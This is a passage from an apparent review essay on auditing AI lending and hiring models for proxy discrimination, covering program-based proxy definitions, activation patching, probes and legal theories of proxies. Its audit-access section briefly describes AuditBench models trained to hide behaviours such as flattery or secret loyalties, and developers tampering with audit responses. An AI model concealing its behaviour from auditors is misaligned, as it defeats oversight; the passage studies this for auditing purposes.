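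Datta and colleagues instead keep a version of all four properties by applying them to the text of the program. Their theorem shows that a definition based on behaviour alone has to reject a property that sounds reasonable, but it doesn't show that their approach is better.

### What depends on how the program is written

A drawback of judging proxy use by a program's text is that two programs with identical behaviour can get different verdicts. Suppose one program compares a coin toss with race, then compares the result with race again, while another just reads the coin toss. Both always give the same answer, but only the first contains a step that tracks race and affects what follows.

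The no-use loan program has the same problem. If it tests in a single step whether the postcode is in the set {W1, B1}, no part of it has any association with race. But a programmer could also write the test as "the postcode is W1, or the postcode is B1". This version contains the smaller test "the postcode is W1", which has an association of 0.21 with race and an influence of 0.31. An auditor with thresholds of 0.2 for association and 0.3 for influence would flag the second version but not the first, though both make the same decision about everyone.

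Datta and colleagues acknowledge that someone could exploit this to hide proxy use, and they assume that the company is cooperating with the audit. Their search can also miss a proxy made up of many expressions that each have a weak influence. It catches some of these cases by regrouping the terms of a sum. For instance, if the first and third of three terms together reveal race, the software tests that pair.

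### From programs to neural networks

Language models also have intermediate results, called activations. As Weerts and colleagues point out, an auditor can identify proxy use in a simple model by inspecting it, for example by looking at the coefficients of a linear regression, but must intervene on a complex one. As the influence measure suggests, the auditor can replace an activation with the one from another application and see whether the decision changes. This technique is called activation patching.

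This comes closer to measuring ordinary use than steering does, because the replacement values come from real applications. In the made-up model whose penalty never applies to real applicants, steering the race signal to 20 changes decisions, but swapping one applicant's signal for another's never does, so the signal's influence is zero. Swapping can still produce combinations that no real applicant has, such as one person's race signal with another's address.

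The list of parts doesn't carry over to language models. A decision tree has a finite number of expressions, and the software can try them all. In a language model, a concept may lie along any direction in activation space, or in a subspace spanned by several directions. There are infinitely many of these, and they aren't listed anywhere. Datta and colleagues noted that writing out a deep network in their programming language would produce a "prohibitively large" program, and that dividing such networks into parts would require new methods. Without an exhaustive search, detection isn't complete, so an auditor who finds no proxy use can't conclude that there is none.

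Soundness also suffers, because the analyst now both constructs the part and tests it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The analyst looks for a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If changing a variable inside the network has the effect the algorithm predicts, the network and the algorithm match.

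Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation between them can be as complicated as the analyst likes. They also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something. The match was 100% accurate, although the models couldn't do the task. An analyst with that much freedom could find a "race variable" in any lending model.

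Most researchers allow only linear translations, such as directions, and the proof doesn't apply to those. But a network may store some concepts in a form that no direction captures. *Parasite Features* (2026) also shows that some linear methods can combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable the analyst was looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A race variable found in a lending model could be the same kind of artefact, so a successful swap is weaker evidence than an expression found by the software in a decision tree.

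### Whether auditors need access to the weights

Examining a model's computation requires access to it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the general case for giving auditors white-box access, which lets them inspect the model's weights and activations and fine-tune it. With black-box access, auditors can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

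Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, as the masked loan program does. A developer who knows the tests can make matters worse by correcting the model's answers on the test cases without changing its reasoning. Black-box auditors also can't study a model separately from the filters around it, and a language model's explanation of a decision often doesn't match how it made the decision.

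They add that test inputs can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule failures out without further assumptions. Internal evidence might do better. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be fairly strong evidence that the model wasn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics. This method seems less promising for showing that a model doesn't use race. Language models are good at inferring race from names, so a classifier will probably be able to read it from their activations whether or not it affects the decision.

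Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could protect trade secrets by having auditors run their analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or work at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors visit the sites they check. Such arrangements are still uncommon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to the internals of leading models is "highly limited" and that developers decide whether to grant it.

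Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on black-box access, which they regard as the minimum any auditor should have. They consider its evidence more conclusive than evidence from other kinds of access, because if a model gives a discriminatory answer to a test application, nobody can dispute that the system produced it. The same test also works on different models and after retraining. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits miss some things, including the developer's intentions, but think full access is often unnecessary.

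*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has since compared the two kinds of access, using 56 models trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to disclose it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tool, which had another model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%, a higher rate than with any white-box tool. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but one tool that steered models towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%. The tools might rank differently for an auditor who suspects a lender of using race, because that auditor already knows what to look for, whereas the agent had to discover an unknown behaviour.

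Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that the value of access depends on the question. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the networks' access to the audited model. When the networks estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions, access to the model's internals reduced their error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More test queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was large enough.

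The result was very different when the auditor had to detect cheating. In this task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had submitted. An auditor that saw only the yes/no predictions scored 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is no better than chance, however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, access to its last hidden layer another 0.06, and access to its first hidden layer another 0.05. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69, and the audited models were tiny classifiers with five inputs.

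These results support Casper and colleagues' concern about developers who tamper with an audit, and they support Cen and Alur when the question is only how large a gap is. Goyal and colleagues didn't test whether auditors can detect proxy use. They explain that access helped little because a gap is a difference between outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to measure it. The masked loan program has no such gap, so extra queries would only confirm more precisely that it approves both groups at the same rate.

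## The view that law and morality decide what counts as a proxy

Datta and colleagues' software finds possible proxies, and a person then judges them. But if law and morality decide what counts as a proxy, some of that judgement has to come before the search. An auditor can't show that a bank's model used Lakisha Washington's postcode as a proxy for race without some idea of what makes a postcode a proxy, and the existing ideas conflict.

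The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson calls the question of what counts as a proxy the hard proxy problem, to distinguish it from the practical problem of keeping proxies out of a model. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), the law professor Hellman sorts the existing answers into those that rely on statistics, on history, and on the decision-maker's intentions, and tests them on two made-up cases.

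In the Facebook case, which comes from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, the law forbids life insurers to use genetic information. An insurer's algorithm receives no genetic test results, but it uses data on whether a customer belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a certain genetic disease. In the redlining case, a bank's algorithm has no data on race, but it predicts repayment from postcodes and so turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants. Redlining originally meant refusing services to whole neighbourhoods because of the race of their residents, but nobody at this bank intends that.

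### Why the feature predicts the outcome

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxies statistically. As Hellman summarises it, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute.

Suppose that 40% of people with a mutation make an insurance claim, compared with 10% of people without it, and that 80% of the Facebook group's members have the mutation, compared with 1% of everyone else. Then 34% of members will claim, compared with about 10% of non-members. But among people with the mutation, members and non-members claim equally often, and the same is true among people without it. The insurer learns nothing about claims from membership that it wouldn't learn from a genetic test, so membership is a proxy.

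Postcodes are different because they also reflect income and wealth, which affect repayment within every racial group. Black applicants from a poor postcode will probably default more often than Black applicants from a rich one, and the same is probably true of white applicants. The postcode helps to predict repayment even among people of the same race, so on this account it isn't a proxy. Hellman considers this a flaw in the account, since many people would call the redlining case proxy discrimination.

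Weerts and colleagues use two further examples to show how Prince and Schwarcz distinguish proxy discrimination from ordinary indirect discrimination. Women tend to drive more safely than men, so an insurer that can't observe how carefully people drive might find that part-time work predicts fewer claims. Part-time work is then a proxy for sex. In the second example, education widens people's vocabulary and also makes them less religious. A hiring algorithm that rewards a wide vocabulary will disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary predicts their qualifications because of education, not religion. Prince and Schwarcz would treat this as ordinary indirect discrimination.

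Evidence from inside a model adds little on this view. The account depends on why a feature predicts claims or repayments in the world, which an analyst would study using records of claims and repayments. Activations could help show that the model relies on the feature, but an analyst can often show this by changing the feature and resubmitting the application.

The account also doesn't fit language models well. Prince and Schwarcz were writing about algorithms that search past records for whatever predicts an outcome, but a bank may ask a language model about a loan without training it on repayments. In Wu and Xiao's simulation, language models relied on group-linked fields even when those fields predicted nothing. Under the account, a field is a proxy only if its predictive power comes from a protected attribute, so these fields wouldn't count, although relying on them is harder to defend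 than what the insurer did.

Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (2026), would drop the question of why a feature predicts. He proposes that the law presume discrimination whenever an algorithm's classifications share too much information with a protected attribute. The measure is mutual information:

$$I(D;Z) = H(D) - H(D\mid Z)$$

Here $D$ is the decision, $Z$ is the attribute and $H$ is entropy, so $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing someone's race reduces uncertainty about the decision. The test applies to the system as a whole, so claimants would no longer have to work out which of a hundred features caused a disparity.

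For yes/no decisions, the measure can give a smaller relative disparity a higher score than a larger one. With two groups of equal size, approval rates of 50% and 40%, which just satisfy the four-fifths rule, give 0.0073 bits. Approval rates of 10% and 5% give only 0.0066 bits, even though one group gets loans half as often as the other. A threshold of 0.007 would therefore flag the first lender and pass the second. Datta and colleagues' masked program would score zero because it approves both groups equally often. Internal evidence would not change the result of Swisher's test, and he thinks that whether a decision-maker "used" a protected characteristic is the wrong question.

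### Where the connection came from

Johnson (2024), in *The Hard Proxy Problem*, argues that a feature must do more than correlate with a protected attribute to count as a proxy for it, but that the decision-maker need not intend it as one. The paper's subtitle, "Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional", uses the word first to mean deliberate and then, as philosophers of mind use it, to mean being about something, as the word "Paris" is about a city. Johnson holds that a postcode can be about race in this second sense even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

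Hellman quotes a definition based on history, in which a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the protected group. This covers the redlining case, since past discrimination helps to explain why Black and white people live in different postcodes. It probably doesn't cover the Facebook case, because people with a genetic disease would want to meet others in the same position even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

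Johnson doesn't require the feature to correlate with the attribute today. Suppose that lenders denied credit to a Black neighbourhood decades ago and its houses never regained their value, but its residents are now as racially mixed as the rest of the city. A model that rejects applicants from that postcode isn't sorting them by race, but the postcode could still be a proxy under Johnson's account. It could not be one under Datta and colleagues' definition, which requires an association with race. A probe for race would not help either, because the postcode no longer carries any information about race. Internal evidence could help show that the postcode affected the decision, but the rest of the case would require historical research.

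Johnson also describes another way for an algorithm to reason by proxy, in which it explicitly represents the protected attribute. She regards the result as ordinary discrimination, however the feature came to be connected with the attribute. Suppose the insurer's model infers from a customer's Facebook group that she probably carries the mutation, and raises her premium because of that inference. Johnson would call this discrimination even though the Facebook group has no history of injustice behind it. Internal evidence could matter a great deal here, because an investigator would have to show that the model represents the mutation itself, not just membership of the group, and that this representation affects the premium.

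### What the decision-maker intended

Under US constitutional law, discrimination requires intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. The armed forces had excluded women from most positions, and 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, and that adopting it "in spite of" a foreseen effect wasn't enough.

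By this standard, neither of Hellman's cases involves a proxy, because neither the insurer nor the bank chose its criterion to exclude the protected group. Machine learning would rarely produce proxies unless someone deliberately set out to use them. Swisher illustrates how this can affect a claimant with the case of Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled. Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. In 2024 a federal court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but his disparate impact claims were still pending when Swisher's essay appeared.

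Internal evidence bears on intention only indirectly. The masked loan program contains one step that sorts applicants by race and another that hides the effect, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for writing both. But a language model's steps are produced by training, so a step that penalises Black applicants is no evidence that anyone wanted it there. A developer who discovered the step and released the model anyway could still argue, following *Feeney*, that it did so in spite of the effect rather than because of it.

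*Feeney* made intention necessary, but US law remains unclear on whether it is sufficient. Suppose a university gives preference to applicants whose parents didn't go to college, in order to admit more Black and Latino students. The Attorney General's memorandum of July 29, 2025, which Hellman quotes, suggests this would be unlawful. It lists "geographic targeting" and "lived experience" among the neutral criteria that can function as proxies, and treats them as violations of federal law if they are designed or applied with the intention of helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used nearly the same words in its 2026 lending rule. Under this definition, a university that favours certain districts in order to admit more Black students is using an unlawful proxy, while the bank in the redlining case is not.

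California's 2025 rules on automated employment decisions define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. In a segregated city, a postcode would qualify whatever the employer intended. Many other things that employers ask about would also qualify, so the definition can't by itself determine which ones they should stop using. Evidence from a model's internals wouldn't help to establish the correlation, but it could help to show that the system relied on the characteristic.

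### Treating a feature as if it were race

Hellman thinks that people use the word "proxy" in all three ways, and that nothing about the word makes one of them correct. She suspects that when people consider the Facebook case, they are asking whether the law should treat the insurer as though it had used a genetic test. She therefore proposes that, in the context of discrimination, calling a feature a proxy means that decisions based on it should face the same scrutiny as decisions based on the protected attribute. Decisions based on a proxy may still pass that scrutiny, as decisions based on race or sex occasionally do.

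Some technical definitions of a proxy already include a legal or moral judgement. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* presents Kilbertus and colleagues' definition of a proxy as a variable that descends causally from the protected attribute, correlates with it and "should not affect the prediction". Only the first two conditions can be established from data.

Hellman compares proxies for race with proxies in voting. Suppose a club lets its president, instead of the absent member, choose who votes on that member's behalf. The club's rules may call the chosen person a proxy, but if the point of a vote is to let people decide for themselves, the arrangement defeats that purpose. Similarly, what should count as a proxy for race depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects people from it.

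People disagree about what it means to treat someone worse "because of" race. Hellman imagines an employer, Jack, who sincerely believes that race is irrelevant to hiring. He chooses Jane, who is white, over Jamal, who is Black, because he unconsciously perceives Jamal as less qualified on account of his race. Jack has discriminated by race if "because of" refers to what caused his decision, but not if it refers to the reasons he himself would recognise.

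A language model that marks down an application after inferring race from the name is much like Jack. Nobody at the bank has treated race as a reason, yet race may have caused the refusal. If causes are what matter, as Hellman believes, a finding from the model's internals that the inference lowered the score could be strong evidence. If only reasons matter, the finding is not evidence unless something the model does is enough like acting for a reason, a possibility Hellman leaves open.

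A causal connection isn't enough for Hellman, though. She thinks the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them, so a proxy must carry a similar social meaning. One of her examples is a hiring system that marked down graduates of two women's colleges, Wellesley and Smith. Rejecting someone for having gone to Wellesley expresses much the same thing as rejecting her for being a woman, so attendance there is a proxy for sex. Postcodes are a less obvious case because their racial meaning comes from the history of redlining. Being the first in one's family to go to college has no such meaning, so in her view the university's preference doesn't use a proxy for race, even though the university chose it for its effect on racial diversity.

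Internal evidence can't settle this part of the question, because the meaning of excluding Wellesley graduates depends on how people understand the college, not on how a model processes its name. This dependence on public understanding creates a difficulty for Hellman's account, because a language model might combine spelling, sentence length and word choice into a feature that tracks race closely but has no name or public meaning. It is hard to see how such a feature could share the social meaning of race. Hellman could perhaps reply that a model with such a feature has in effect perceived the writer's race, and that no proxy is involved.

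According to Hellman, the philosopher Lily Hu thinks that some of the correlations machine learning finds reveal part of what being Black in a society consists in. A model that relied on them would be relying on race itself rather than on a proxy for it. Hellman answers that this distinction often makes no practical difference, since the law should treat a proxy and the attribute alike. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, it hardly matters whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or part of it. The distinction does matter to auditors, because they usually try to isolate race by comparing applicants with the same income and neighbourhood. If Hu is right, that could remove part of what they want to measure.

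Johnson intends her account to be descriptive, but Hellman doubts that it is. Johnson takes the feeling that a case is morally dubious as a sign that it involves a proxy. Hellman suggests that an account built on such feelings may instead reflect which features people think should be treated like race.

Johnson could reply by drawing on her later paper. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) discusses a neutral concept of bias, which she has defended elsewhere, and proposes judging concepts by how well they help people explain and change things. Human vision, for example, is biased towards assuming that light comes from above, which makes some flat, shaded circles look like bumps. Scientists can identify that bias and explain its origin without deciding whether it is bad. The same concept covers an evaluator who openly believes women are worse at mathematics, one who sincerely rejects that belief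 but is still influenced by the stereotype, and a program trained mostly on the records of successful men.

Applied to proxies, this suggests that moral unease is only a clue, much as pain can lead a doctor to a disease without defining it. Johnson could add that a descriptive concept can supply a reason for treating a feature like race, which Hellman's can't. If "proxy" simply means "feature that should be treated like race", then being a proxy can't be the reason for treating it that way. This seems a good reason to have some descriptive concept, but it doesn't show that the concept should be based on history. Datta and colleagues' definition is also descriptive, and it can classify the same postcode differently from a history-based one.

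### Criteria inseparable from the attribute

Courts in the UK and EU have had to decide when a criterion counts as the protected attribute. They treat a decision as direct discrimination if it rests on a criterion "inextricably linked" to the attribute, whatever the decision-maker intended. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's highest court found such a link between pregnancy and sex. Weerts and colleagues conclude from *Maruko* (2008) that a model that used marriage to predict creditworthiness would directly discriminate by sexual orientation in a country where same-sex couples couldn't marry.

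UK courts require an exact correspondence between the people a criterion disadvantages and the protected group. The classic case is *James v Eastleigh* (1990), about a swimming pool that was free for people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age got in free. The correspondence was sufficient because everyone the rule disadvantaged was a man, even though many men lost nothing by it.

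The EU court has been less strict about how closely a proxy must match the protected attribute. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief wasn't direct discrimination, because anyone may have a belief. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. Such a ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge, so it doesn't correspond exactly to religion.

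Even a perfect correlation may not satisfy a court. In the census dataset that Weerts and colleagues examined, all 23 people from Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. They doubt that a court would find an inextricable link between the two, partly because the group was so small and partly because the EU court in *Jyske Finans* (2017) refused to presume that everyone born in a country shares one ethnic origin. By contrast, they think the entries "husband" and "wife" are almost certainly inseparable from sex, since a husband would have been called a wife but for his sex. Weerts and colleagues infer from the cases that courts want a deterministic link like this, not just a high probability, though no court has said so explicitly.

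Neither of Hellman's cases would pass the UK test, because friends and relatives of people with the disease may join the Facebook group, and people of more than one race live in most postcodes. A combination of features might pass even if each feature alone fails. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began admitting girls in a certain year. Knowing that someone attended the school doesn't reveal their sex, unless they are also known to be over a certain age. Internal evidence could help uncover such combinations, although it isn't clear how complicated a combination courts would accept.

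The criterion must also have had a significant influence on the decision, though it need not be the main reason. In the UK case *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that he wouldn't have dismissed her if she had been a man, but the tribunal held that he dismissed her because the relationship had broken down and that her sex was only part of the background.

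An auditor can test the influence of an obvious criterion without looking inside the model. If a hiring model marks down CVs that contain the word "women's", deleting the word and resubmitting the CV should reveal it. Weerts and colleagues note that subtler signals, such as writing style, are much harder to change without changing other things, so evidence from inside the model could be most useful for detecting their influence.

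But even if an auditor showed that a model had inferred race and used the inference, the inference wouldn't correspond exactly to race, because models make mistakes, as they did in Dasanaike's study. If the inference is treated as a criterion, it might fail the UK test for the same reason a postcode does.

Another form of direct discrimination avoids this problem. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), on which Weerts and colleagues build, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth distinguish inseparable criteria from cases in which a protected attribute influenced the decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not. The employer in the Equality Act's notes who misjudges an applicant's race from his name falls into the second category, because even a wrong guess can lead to a rejection.

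If courts extended this reasoning to language models, they would want to know whether the model had inferred that Lakisha Washington was Black and whether that inference had counted against her. Internal evidence bears on both questions. In an abstract published by McGill University (2025), Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argue that important types of algorithmic discrimination are neither direct nor indirect and belong in a new category, which can also cover some cases of implicit bias in people. Judges have so far decided cases about unconscious discrimination largely by intuition, and Weerts and colleagues found no clear test in those cases that could apply to a machine.

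## Whether reading an attribute from a model's activations shows that it is used

Researchers usually train a probe to find out whether a model has inferred applicants' race. They run the model on many applications from people whose race they know, save an activation from each, and train the probe to predict race from the saved activations, without changing the language model itself.

The simplest probe is linear. It gives each activation $h$ a score:

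$$\text{score}(h)=w\cdot h+b$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until one group's scores tend to be higher than the other's. $w$ is a direction in activation space, like the average difference that Tripathy and Buckmann calculated, but the two may differ. The researchers then score applications they left out of training.

Researchers often report a probe's result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen Black applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen white one. If two Black applicants score 3 and 1 and two white applicants score 2 and 0, the Black applicant scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that separates the groups completely gets 1.

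A high AUC on new applications means that a probe can predict race from the activations. By 2020, researchers had objected to concluding anything more, because the probe may have learned to predict race on its own and the model may not use the information.

### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

If a language model's activations encode that an applicant is called Lakisha, a probe could learn from its training labels that people called Lakisha are usually Black, even if the language model has never associated the name with race.

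To measure how much a probe can learn by memorising, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on a real task and a control task. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could predict these labels only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

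A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity, so the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the flexible probe's was 4.5. The flexible probe's success is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe did almost as well when the labels were meaningless. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

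*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task differs too much from real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how much effort it takes to extract the labels, so that probes that learn from few examples score better.

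Researchers still use control tasks, and some adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that might have succeeded just by detecting an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. Its control task therefore gave all activations from the same position the same random label. With loan applications, the likely shortcut is memorising individual names. Researchers could give each name a random label, or test the probe only on names absent from its training data. A probe that recognises unfamiliar Black-associated names must be relying on something those names share in the activations, although this could be spelling.

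A probe may also succeed because the input text already contains the information it is trained to detect. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* reports a probe that detected whether a prompt presented demographic information as relevant to a decision. Its AUC was 0.93, but a classifier using only which words appeared in the prompt reached 0.82. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) ran biographies through several trained models and through copies with random weights. In some of the later layers, gender was easier to extract from the random copies than from the trained models. The random copies had learned nothing about gender, so the information must have come from the biographies.

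### Information the model doesn't need

A probe that passes all these checks can still find information that the model doesn't use in its decisions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence's main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then tested whether a probe could tell past from present tense using the models' activations for new sentences.

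A probe could detect tense in a model's activations about as well when the model had been trained only on the past tense as when it had been trained on both tenses. For one model, the probe was right 82.2% of the time after the model was trained on the past tense alone and 82.4% after it was trained on both, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the word vectors that the models started with, which earlier training on other text had produced. When a similar model started from random vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%.

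A large language model that a bank asks about loans has learned to predict all kinds of text. Information about race can help with that prediction even if it has no effect on lending decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models' answers, where a model may associate a surname with high status without favouring it in a later decision.

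### Why a perfect score says little

Many bias tests use pairs of sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". A probe can usually separate these perfectly, but any model that handles pronouns properly has to treat "he" and "she" differently.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, tested probes for gender, race, religion and age on six models: BERT, Qwen2.5-7B and four versions of GPT-2. When every sentence contained an explicit cue, such as "man" or "woman", the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of the sentences contained a cue and the rest had neutral words such as "person", the AUC on the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

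Hai and Li explain the drop by treating the activations of sentences with a cue as two clusters, one for each group. The centres of the clusters are a distance $s$ apart, measured in standard deviations of the activations within a cluster. Sentences without a cue lie halfway between the centres, whichever group they are labelled with. If a share $\alpha$ of the sentences carry a cue, the best AUC that any probe can achieve follows from picking one sentence from each group at random:

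- Both carry a cue with probability $\alpha^2$. The probe then ranks them correctly with probability $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $x$.
- Only one carries a cue with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$. The distance between them is then only $s/2$ on average, so the probe is right with probability $\Phi(s/(2\sqrt{2}))$.
- Neither carries a cue with probability $(1-\alpha)^2$, and the probe can only guess.

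Adding these together gives

$$\text{AUC}_{\max}=\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right)+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, both sentences carry a cue in 9% of pairings, one does in 42%, and neither does in 49%. If $s=2$, the best AUC is $0.09\times0.921+0.42\times0.760+0.245$, or about 0.65. If $s=8$, it is about 0.75. Moving the clusters further apart hardly raises the AUC, because the formula never exceeds 0.755 at this $\alpha$. An AUC of 0.7 could therefore come from a model that separates the groups very clearly whenever a sentence carries a cue.

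When every sentence carries a cue, the formula reduces to $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$, which is already above 0.997 at a separation of $s=4$. Hai and Li measured separations from about 8 to about 40, so separations that differed fivefold all gave perfect scores. Part of the separation came from the repetitive wording of the test sentences. When another language model paraphrased them, the separations fell by roughly half or more, with Qwen's separation for gender falling from 8.3 to 2.8.

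Real applications without an obvious cue can still contain weak evidence, so they aren't neutral in Hai and Li's sense. Hai and Li tested this with 160 sentences that described 16 professions without mentioning anyone's gender. A probe trained only on sentences with explicit gender words distinguished male-dominated professions from female-dominated ones, with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.87. Probes trained directly on the profession sentences scored 1.000, but that result is less informative because the same professions seem to have appeared in both the training and test sentences. A probe could therefore have memorised which group each profession belonged to. The first result is closer to what an auditor would look for, since it suggests that the activations for a job title lean towards the gender people associate with it.

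### When a failed probe means nothing

If few applications contain cues to race, a probe for race can fail even though the model represents race clearly in those that do. With 100 test texts split evenly between two groups, the AUC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. For an auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting a real signal and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, the true AUC has to be about 0.64.

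Hai and Li give a formula for the smallest share of texts that must carry a cue:

$$\alpha^*\approx\frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta}+z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test texts. The two $z$ values are 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 for an 80% chance of detection. With $s=2$ and $n=100$, the formula gives about 25%.

The formula is an approximation for modest separations. Solving the AUC equation directly gives 29% at $s=2$. At $s=8$ the formula gives 6%, but the true figure is about 16%, because even a perfectly clear cue can't help with texts that don't contain it.

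If only 10% of the texts carry a cue, an auditor needs about 790 test texts at $s=2$. These figures assume the best possible probe. In Hai and Li's simulations, probes trained on limited data needed cues in about 2 to 2.5 times as many texts as the theory predicted. More flexible probes usually did worse because they needed more training data. The choice of layer also mattered, and the last layer was never the best in the models where Hai and Li checked every layer.

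Suppose a bank removes names from its applications, an auditor probes the model's activations for race, and the probe does no better than chance. If the test used 100 applications and few of them contained any other clue to the applicant's race, the auditor should report that the test was underpowered. The result doesn't show that the model is unbiased.

### Where identity can be read and where it matters

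The place in a model where a probe best reads an attribute may not be where that attribute affects the answer. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared Mistral-7B's activations with American opinion surveys for 169 groups, each defined by two characteristics, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each pair of groups defined by the same two kinds of characteristic, Robbani measured how differently their members had answered the surveys and how far apart the model's activations were when a prompt described a member of each group.

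At some places in the model, the two sets of distances matched fairly well. For groups defined by age and political party, the correlation was about 0.6 after correcting for the search through more than a thousand places. For groups defined by race and religion, it was only 0.21 to 0.32. The places with the closest match were usually attention heads, small components within a layer that move information between tokens.

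Replacing the whole identity in a prompt hardly changed the model's predicted survey answers, moving them by less than 2% of their average error. Robbani then patched activations from one group's prompt into another's, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answers moved towards the real answers of the group the activations came from. The clearest effect (p = 0.002) was for groups defined by race and political ideology, where the activations matched the surveys relatively poorly. For the groups where they matched best, no layer had an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

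One attention head in layer 11 matched the surveys to some degree for all six kinds of group. But when Robbani patched that head alone for groups defined by race and religion, the answers moved in the wrong direction. An auditor who found the head with a probe and concluded that it was the model's mechanism for identity would have been wrong.

A probe on that head also predicted the groups' survey answers 21% to 31% more accurately than the model did. Most of this advantage seems to have come from information about the question, not about the group. Averaging other groups' real answers to the same question worked better than the probe, and the probe could barely rank the groups on any particular question. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model had knowledge about the groups that it didn't use in its answers.

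The patching results come from one model and only 12 pairs of groups for each kind of grouping. The effect for race and ideology was significant at layer 11, which Robbani had chosen in advance, but not after correcting for a search over all 32 layers. Patching one layer could also miss information that the model stores in several. Still, the results don't support the assumption that an attribute matters most where it is easiest to read.

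### Readable before it has an effect

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied the same question at eight stages of training in six sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved during training. At each stage, Xun trained probes on the activations to predict the correct answers to simple tasks unrelated to demographics, then steered each model along the probe's direction to see whether its answers changed.

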